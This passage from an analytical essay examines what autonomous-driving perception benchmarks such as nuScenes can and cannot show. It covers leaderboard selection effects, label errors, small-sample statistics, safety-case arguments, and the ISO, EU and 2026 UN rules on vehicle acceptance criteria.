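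These losses do not carry over to pedestrian detection, because the streets stay the same between visits but the pedestrians change. Lilja and colleagues accept that splitting the data by time tests object detection fairly. A detector could still benefit from knowing the background, however. Lilja and colleagues mention that other researchers have observed this problem in 3D object detection, but their own experiments do not measure it.

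Location does affect detector performance in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained one detector on San Francisco scenes and another on suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, then tested both in San Francisco. On the version of average precision that accounts for heading, the local detector scored 47.6 for pedestrians and the suburban one scored 29.7. The suburban training data had only about a tenth as many pedestrian boxes, which may explain much of the difference. The amounts of vehicle data were closer, and the vehicle scores were 49.2 and 42.5.

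Sun and colleagues took Waymo's test scenes from an area they kept out of the training data, so a model should benefit less there from having memorised streets. Lilja and colleagues nevertheless list Waymo among the datasets without a geographic split.

### Many attempts at one test

A benchmark's test split stays the same for years while developers keep submitting to it. Some submissions will score well by chance, and the leaderboard puts those at the top.

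Suppose every team submits an equally good detector with a true mAP of 60, and luck with the test scenes shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 entries will then score about 61.5 on average, the best of 100 about 62.5, and the best of 1,000 about 63.2. The top score would rise as teams submitted more entries, even without any progress in perception. In practice the effect is smaller, because the same scenes tend to be hard for different detectors, and the luck they share moves their scores together without changing their ranking.

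Hidden labels and submission limits restrict this kind of selection. Waymo's limit of three test submissions in 30 days still allows a team about 36 attempts a year. The validation split has published labels and no limit, so developers can tune a detector to it repeatedly before they submit.

The mapping experiments give indirect evidence of how much such tuning matters. Developers had chosen components by comparing them on the original validation data, and at least one chosen component lost its advantage on new data. The ranking of whole systems mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the larger differences were real. Neither finding separates the effect of repeated comparison from that of memorised streets.

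Lucky selection may add a point or two to a score, but it cannot account for a large lead. In the first nuScenes challenge, Megvii's detector beat PointPillars by about 22 points, with an mAP of 52.8 against 30.5. Later improvements of half a point are more doubtful because they are small enough for lucky selection to explain.

### Errors in the labels

Caesar et al. and Sun et al. both describe using experienced annotators and several rounds of checking, but neither reports an error rate for the finished labels. KITTI's 2% figure is the share of hard boxes that people could not recognise, not the share of wrong labels.

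Wrong labels, like ambiguous ones, matter more for a strict pass mark than for a ranking. Suppose one pedestrian label in 1,000 marks a spot where nobody is standing. A detector that misses one real pedestrian in 100,000 would then appear to miss about 101 in 100,000, and nearly all of those "misses" would be the annotators' mistakes. A detector that misses twice as many real people would appear to miss about 102, so the test could not distinguish between the two.

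People the annotators missed cause the opposite problem. The benchmark counts a false detection for each one a detector finds, and does not penalise a detector that misses them too. Annotators probably miss people most often where perception is hardest. Caesar and colleagues note that objects in poor light are harder to annotate, and they labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it.

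Engineers can reduce the problem by rechecking each apparent miss to decide whether the detector or the label was wrong. This is feasible for a few hundred misses, but it does not reveal people whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked.

### A planner without cameras or lidar

A system can score well without the ability the score is supposed to measure. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a small neural network that predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It receives no camera images, lidar data or list of objects.

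In an open-loop test, a program compares the planned path with the one the human driver took, and the planner's output does not affect the scene. On this test, AD-MLP did about as well as planners that use cameras.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Average distance from the driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD-Base | yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP | no | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
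| AD-MLP without the command | no | 0.35 m | 0.23% |

The command partly reveals the driver's path, because the team set it to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moved more than 2 m sideways in the following three seconds. But even without the command, AD-MLP came closer to that path than either of the other two, probably because most nuScenes driving is nearly straight. In the training data, almost 70% of the changes in heading were under 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so continuing the current motion is usually a good guess.

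*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) removed the recorded past positions from the input, because they might give away part of the answer, and confirmed that the car's own motion dominates the results on this test. *DriveE2E* (2025) put the network, AD-MLP, in control of a simulated car and reported that it completed about 1% of its drives successfully. AD-MLP also had the largest error of the compared planners on *DriveE2E*'s own open-loop test, whose scenes involve more varied driving. Part of the fault therefore seems to lie with the nuScenes recordings rather than with open-loop testing itself.

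AD-MLP's result concerns planning. It does not show that a model can rank high on a detection leaderboard without perception, since no network can infer where a pedestrian is standing from the car's speed. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy. The result matters for perception because researchers also use planning scores to argue that a system perceives well, and on nuScenes such scores are weak evidence of that.

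Zhai and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring. The program divides the ground into 0.5 m squares and reports a collision if the car and an object occupy the same square. By this rule, the human drivers "collided" in about 2% of the validation samples, although none of them hit anything. With 0.6 m squares, the share rose to 3%. The planners' published collision rates are lower than that, so the program presumably excludes most of these samples, and therefore some of the closest encounters in the data.

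### Weather, places and rare objects

Abbaspour and colleagues write that developers build test subsets to evaluate a system across different scenarios and ODDs. Dividing the fifty minutes of driving in the nuScenes test split among several conditions leaves little data for each. The nuScenes splits have the same distribution of countries, rain and darkness as the whole dataset, so we can estimate how much of each condition the test split contains and what a perfect score on that amount would show.

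| Condition | Share of the data | Approximate time in the test split | 95% upper limit with no severe misses (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55% | 28 minutes | 6.5 |
| Singapore | 45% | 23 minutes | 8 |
| Rain | 19.4% | 10 minutes | 19 |
| Night | 11.6% | 6 minutes | 31 |
| Rain at night, if rain is equally common by day and night | 2.3% | 1 minute | 160 |

The label "rain" covers any scene with drops on the windscreen, whether or not it was still raining. Three detectors lost at most 10% of their mAP in these scenes, and one improved slightly. At night the same detectors lost between 36% and 58%, but there are only about six minutes of night test data.

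Neither nuScenes nor Waymo's dataset can be used to show that a detector works on a snowy road in Norway. The nuScenes drivers recorded in sun, rain and cloud, mostly at intersections, and averaged 16 km/h, so their data provide little evidence of how a detector performs on motorways. Waymo's training and validation data contain 806 scenes by day, 102 at night and 92 at dawn, all from three places in Arizona and California.

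Some types of object are even scarcer. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card summarising the dataset, lists 493,322 boxes for cars, but 1,072 for strollers, 787 for animals, 503 for wheelchairs and 49 for ambulances. At two labelled frames per second, an object can have at most about 40 boxes in a scene, so the 49 ambulance boxes could come from two vehicles. The detection challenge leaves out strollers, animals, wheelchairs, ambulances and road debris because its organisers dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

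The challenge groups children with adults, construction workers and police officers in a single pedestrian class. Children account for 2,066 of about 220,000 pedestrian boxes. If the test split has a similar share, a detector that missed every child would lose less than one percentage point of pedestrian recall.

### Small gaps between entries

AD-MLP's collision rate of 0.19% is about a third higher than VAD-Base's 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples. The rates correspond to about nine collisions and seven, and their 95% confidence intervals, 0.09% to 0.35% and 0.06% to 0.30%, mostly overlap. If no sample appears in both counts, a nine-to-seven split of 16 collisions could easily be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least that uneven in 80% of cases.

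In the nuScenes tracking results, the ranking of two trackers reversed between the validation and test splits. The tracker based on MonoDIS scored 4.5% on the validation split, ahead of the one based on PointPillars at 3.5%, but on the test split PointPillars led with 2.9% to 1.8%. Each split has 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of data, with similar shares of rain and night, so a project that accepted the better tracker would have chosen differently depending on which split it used.

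For detectors, the size of the interval depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose a test contains 300 pedestrians with 40 boxes each. Detector A has a recall of 91% and detector B 90%. If we treat their results as independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / n + 0.90 × 0.10 / n).

If all 12,000 boxes count as independent trials, the margin of error is 0.7 points, and A's one-point lead looks secure. But if each detector finds a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, there are only 300 independent trials. The margin of error is then 4.7 points, and B may well be the better detector.

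Testing both detectors on the same pedestrians narrows the margin of error, because only pedestrians whom one detector finds and the other misses affect the difference. If A alone finds 15 pedestrians and B alone finds 12, A again leads by 3 of 300, or one point. The margin of error falls from 4.7 points to about 3.4, which is still more than three times the lead.

There is no such simple formula for the uncertainty in average precision, but organisers can estimate it by resampling. They draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 in the test split, allowing repeats, and calculate both detectors' scores on that selection. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the lower-ranked detector scores higher. Drawing whole scenes instead of single frames keeps neighbouring frames together, which avoids treating 40 views of one pedestrian as 40 pedestrians. Entrants can do the same on the validation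 split, where they have the labels. Resampling cannot add conditions that the recordings lack, such as snow, so even a detector that leads in all 1,000 draws has not been tested in those conditions.

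## What a safety case can take from a benchmark result

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in a town, by day and in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h. Its safety case contains this argument:

1. Our detector has the best published score on nuScenes.
2. It therefore detects pedestrians better than any other published detector.
3. Perception in our cars is therefore safe enough.
4. Our cars are therefore acceptably safe for pedestrians.

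None of these steps follows from the one before. Even the second is doubtful, because the nuScenes score covers ten classes, and a detector can rank first by being unusually good at detecting trucks and buses. Five other steps are missing.

| Missing step | Gap in the argument | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | First place does not limit how many pedestrians the detector may miss | A limit on injuries, and a permitted failure rate derived from it |
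| ODD match | The recordings come from Boston and Singapore, and from another car's sensors | Recordings from the town with the company's own sensors |
| Safety-relevant errors | A distant pedestrian counts as much as one in the car's path | A definition of a dangerous miss for this planner and these brakes |
| Confidence | The test split lasts 50 minutes | Enough independent encounters to support the claimed rate |
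| Integration | The detector ran alone on recordings | Tests of the detector inside the complete car |

Integration is easy to overlook because the company may believe it is installing the same detector that ranked first on the benchmark. If that detector takes half a second longer to run on the car's computer than on the research group's, a car moving at about 50 km/h travels another 7 m before the planner receives the detection of a pedestrian. If engineers compress the model to make it faster, the car runs a different version from the one the benchmark tested.

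### A repaired argument

A repaired version starts from harm and mentions nuScenes only near the end. It can reuse the invented figures from the earlier derivation, in which the company allowed 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour to pedestrians who step into the road. Its top claim is that the cars stay within this limit on the town's streets, by day, in dry weather and at up to 50 km/h. Six claims support it:

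1. **The limit is acceptable.** The company explains which human injury rate it started from, which margin it applied and why the authority should accept both.
2. **The limit allows one failure to react in 100,000 such encounters.** Traffic data from the town support the assumed number of encounters and the chance of injury. The company allots half of the failures to perception, which leaves one in 200,000.
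3. **Perception fails dangerously if the planner has no confirmed pedestrian by the time she is 25 m away.** The car needs 19 m to stop, so the planner has 6 m, or 0.4 seconds, in reserve.
4. **Perception, as installed, fails no more often than that.** The evidence consists of separate tests of each sensor, an analysis of what could blind several sensors at once, and recordings from the town with separate results for low sun, parked vans and children.
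5. **The car stops when perception reports a pedestrian in time.** Engineers test the planner and brakes on a track and in simulation.
6. **The company will notice if an assumption is wrong.** It records late detections and near-misses after release, and has decided in advance which results would take the cars off the road.

The nuScenes result belongs under the fourth claim, as one reason for choosing this detector over others. If the company deleted it, the safety case would lose part of its explanation for that choice, but the top claim would keep all of its support.

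The fourth claim is also the hardest to prove. A direct test would need 600,000 encounters without a dangerous miss, which would take 60 million hours of driving at one encounter per 100 hours. The company therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence. If the combined evidence is too weak, the company could lower the speed limit. At 30 km/h the car stops in about 8.5 m, so if a pedestrian is first reported at 25 m, there are two seconds in reserve instead of 0.4. At ten frames per second, the perception system then has about 20 further frames in which to detect her, instead of four.

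### Claims that a benchmark result can support

Benchmark results remain useful in a safety case for narrower claims.

| Claim | What the benchmark contributes | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A is a better starting point than B | A clear lead on the same recordings | The same comparison on recordings from the ODD, at the speed of the car's computer |
| A candidate is unfit for use | Repeated misses of nearby people | A check that the labels are right and that the planner would have reacted wrongly |
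| An update has made the detector worse | More misses on a fixed set of recordings | A review of each new miss, and a simulation of the serious ones |
| The detector is weak in some condition | A gap between, for example, its day and night scores | More recordings of that condition, and a decision to fix or exclude it |
| A supplier's accuracy figure is genuine | A score from a server with hidden labels | Proof that the supplier delivered the same version |

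Engineers detect a regression by comparing the old and updated versions object by object. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the update misses 14 that the old version found but finds 4 that the old version missed. Recall drops by only one percentage point, and mAP may even rise if the update is better at detecting cars. But if the two versions were equally good at detecting pedestrians, at least 14 of the 18 changes would be new misses in only about 1.5% of cases. The engineers should look at those 14 pedestrians before releasing the update.

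The reverse inference, that an update with no measured regression has not become worse, is weaker. If an update misses two objects that the previous version detected and detects two that the previous version missed, these recordings show no sign of regression, but the update may still have become worse at something they do not contain.

Bad benchmark results are generally easier to use in a safety case than good ones. The three nuScenes detectors did much worse at night, which gave their developers good reason to exclude night driving from an ODD, even though they had only a few minutes of night data. A good score on the same data would have been weak evidence for including night driving.

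### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The repaired argument has roughly the form that ISO 21448 prescribes. The standard defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" (ISO, 2022). The criterion can be numerical or qualitative. One example is a limit of one accident per X km, taken from traffic statistics, with X left unspecified. Another compares an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system to a gust of side wind, which drivers have shown they can handle.

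A validation target for such a criterion could be Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO notes that targets depend on the market and the operating scenarios, and that one criterion may need several targets. A company could in theory name a nuScenes score as a validation target, but it would have to argue from that score to the accident rate, and that argument would need every step the table lists as missing.

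No test can settle which risk is unreasonable. ISO refers that question to "valid societal moral concepts".

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Developers refine the safety requirements for such a part into requirements for the trained model and its data, and collect evidence that these are met. The standard describes this process but does not set a general acceptable error rate for pedestrian detection.

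### Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act

Of these texts, the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a pass mark for a model. Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A company that picks whichever detector tops a leaderboard has not met this requirement, because it learns the winning score only after the test. The act lets the provider choose the metric and threshold.

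However, the article does not apply directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the two main laws on approving motor vehicles, from most of the act. Instead, Article 109 obliges the European Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for automated vehicles. Those rules could therefore impose predefined thresholds on carmakers in some form.

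### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

The existing technical rules are older than the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park, so it would cover the cars in the example.

The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives the validation targets from them. It has to consider accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such systems to market. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would average one death about every 2.7 years. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk, which the European Commission defines as a higher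 overall risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations.

The same regulation contains firmer numbers for single situations. In town and country driving at up to 60 km/h, the car has to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides her, it has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For people and vehicles that enter the car's lane, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

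t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the closing speed, β the deceleration (6 m/s² if all passengers are belted), ρ the 0.1 seconds until braking starts, and τ the 0.3 seconds until it reaches full force. At 50 km/h this gives 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 m. The rule covers only road users who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they entered the lane, so at ten frames per second perception has about seven frames in which to find them.

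These are public pass marks, but they apply to what the car does. The European Commission names missed and false detections as possible causes of danger but sets no permitted rate for either. It also lists objects the system may have to respond to, including wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo. The nuScenes detection challenge does not score wheelchairs or debris, so even the best score on it would be no evidence for this part of an application.

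The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. Manufacturers now have to make arrangements with everyone who helps develop or run the system, including suppliers, so that safety management covers their work. A carmaker that buys its detector would therefore need far more from the supplier than a leaderboard ranking.

### The 2026 United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones. At the same session, it adopted a companion text for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists this text as No. 185.

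UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release. The evidence goes into a safety case of claims, arguments and supporting records, which an authority can review. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the adoption, stresses that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

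The standard of comparison is a "competent and careful" driver. This is stricter than comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or sleepy. The standard has no set numerical value, and proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls it a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer could compare its cars with a model of an attentive driver's reaction time, and another could remove drunk and speeding drivers from the crash statistics. The two methods may yield quite different limits. The guidance was still a draft in the spring, and the responsible working party was due to discuss it in September 2026.

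Some countries may go further than the UN text. China's representative announced national rules based on it but with more detailed provisions, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

| Text | Numbers | Comparison with human drivers | Who sets the acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | None, only placeholders in examples | Optional | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No general error rate | Only through the vehicle's requirements | The developer |
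| AI Act, Article 9(8) | None, but thresholds must precede the test | No | The provider (does not apply directly to cars) |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Collision-avoidance values, and an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Yes, with manual driving in comparable services | The manufacturer |
| UN texts of June 2026 | No single performance metric | Yes, with a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer, subject to review |

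None of the five accepts a car because its detector ranks well or sets a minimum score for the detector. A company that wants a pass mark for perception has to derive and defend its own.

### Choosing test images by risk

If developers have to assemble their own evidence, they need to decide which recordings to examine most closely. Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a method for this in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. RISC stands for "risk-informed slice coverage", and a slice is a group of recordings that share a risky condition, such as darkness or a pedestrian near a parked vehicle.

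Engineers first list risky conditions, with a language model making suggestions that they review. They then write a simple rule for recognising each condition, for instance a low average brightness for night. Each slice gets a weight, which rises with four factors:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance.

Overreliance is the danger that people trust the system in this condition because it does well on average. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty. Engineers examine the highest-scoring images and report how many images each slice contained.

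Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, using YOLOv8n, a small, widely used detector. Three methods each selected 200 images. The share of images that contained a missed pedestrian and belonged to at least one risk slice was 34.0% for random selection, 35.0% for a simple rule that imitated manual selection, and 98.5% for selection by highest risk score.

Most of the increase seems to come from leaving out images that could not count as a success, and little from the weights. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a risk score of zero and could not count, whatever the detector missed in them. Random selection from all 1,000 could therefore reach only about 37% on average, and it reached 34.0%. Random selection from the 366 images with a positive score would probably have reached around 90%.

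A second weakness, more directly related to safety, is that the rules for small, partly hidden and crowded pedestrians use the detector's own output. If the detector misses every pedestrian in a clear daylight image, none of those rules applies, so the image scores zero and is ranked last even though the detector failed completely. This may explain why the detector found only 4.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random sample but 12.7% in the supposedly harder one. Hüger acknowledges that the rules and the detector may fail together, and suggests keeping a random sample as a control. Rules based on the human labels, or on another sensor, would avoid the problem.

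The reporting rule is the more useful half of the proposal. Only two of the 1,000 images counted as night scenes and three as glare, and the risk-based selection included both night scenes but none of the glare images. Under RISC, engineers still publish the detector's overall result, but they have to state that it contains almost no evidence about night and glare. Even a perfect result on two independent night scenes would be compatible with a detector that fails in 78% of night scenes. Hüger does not say how many images a slice needs to count as covered, so engineers would have to derive that number from the failure rate they want to claim.

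### Lessons from 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues looked for similar gaps in 210 AI safety benchmarks, most of which test language models. They coded each benchmark by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how its score relates to the real world. They found that 170 test only risks that the designers already knew and had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. The team treats these counts as indicative.

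Their ten recommendations include publishing blind spots, justifying scales of severity, recording exact versions and adding safety margins for conditions that the test does not cover. One recommendation comes with a calculation. Models refuse most harmful requests, but some kinds of request are far more common than others, so the team multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make them:

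calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

For one model, the refusal rates were 95.1% for hateful content and 84.8% for sexual content. With prevalences of 0.14% and 5.93%, the formula gives about 7 and 900 failures per 100,000 requests. The paper prints about 120 for the second figure, which does not follow from its inputs. The calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 130, compared with about three for the non-refusal rates of 4.9% and 15.2%.

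Engineers can apply the same step to perception. If a detector misses 1% of adults and 5% of people with pushchairs, but adults step into the road 100 times as often, adults account for 20 times as many misses. Engineers should consider severity as well as prevalence, because some rare encounters are also the most severe.

### The case against public pass marks

A benchmark could still publish a minimum score, such as 95% recall for pedestrians within 40 m. There are three main objections to this.

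The first is false assurance. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a certificate marked "passed" would probably create a stronger one than a rank does. Buyers and officials who have no time to read the test conditions would see only the verdict. One could reply that companies already advertise their ranks, from which the public learns even less. A verdict that included its test conditions, as RISC requires, would be an improvement, provided people repeated the conditions along with the verdict.

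Tuning is a more serious problem because it can make the mark favour the worse detector. Suppose the test contains 900 pedestrians in plain view and 100 who are partly hidden.

| | Found in plain view | Found partly hidden | Total recall | Result at a mark of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 891 of 900 | 59 of 100 | 95.0% | Pass |
| Detector B | 846 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 93.6% | Fail |

A team that wants to pass will work on the 900, where most of the points are. If half the people who step in front of the car come from behind something, A finds 79% of them and B finds 92%. A leaderboard creates the same incentive, but nobody has to treat its winner as approved. Organisers could make tuning harder by setting a separate minimum for each group and regularly replacing the hidden test recordings, but this would require more labelling and leave smaller samples per group.

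The third objection is that a pass mark fits only one vehicle, and better test data cannot resolve this objection. A mark strict enough for every vehicle would reject detectors that are adequate for a slow shuttle, while a looser one would pass detectors that are unsafe in a fast car.

Regulators avoid this difficulty by testing the complete car, so the detector, planner and brakes pass or fail together. The EU, for example, requires cars to avoid hitting a crossing pedestrian at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Benchmark organisers have no car to test, but they could publish each detector's miss rate at several distances, with the number of different pedestrians used to calculate each rate. Each carmaker could then compare the rate at a suitable distance, such as 25 m for a car that stops in 19 m or 40 m for one that needs 33 m, with a limit derived for its own car.
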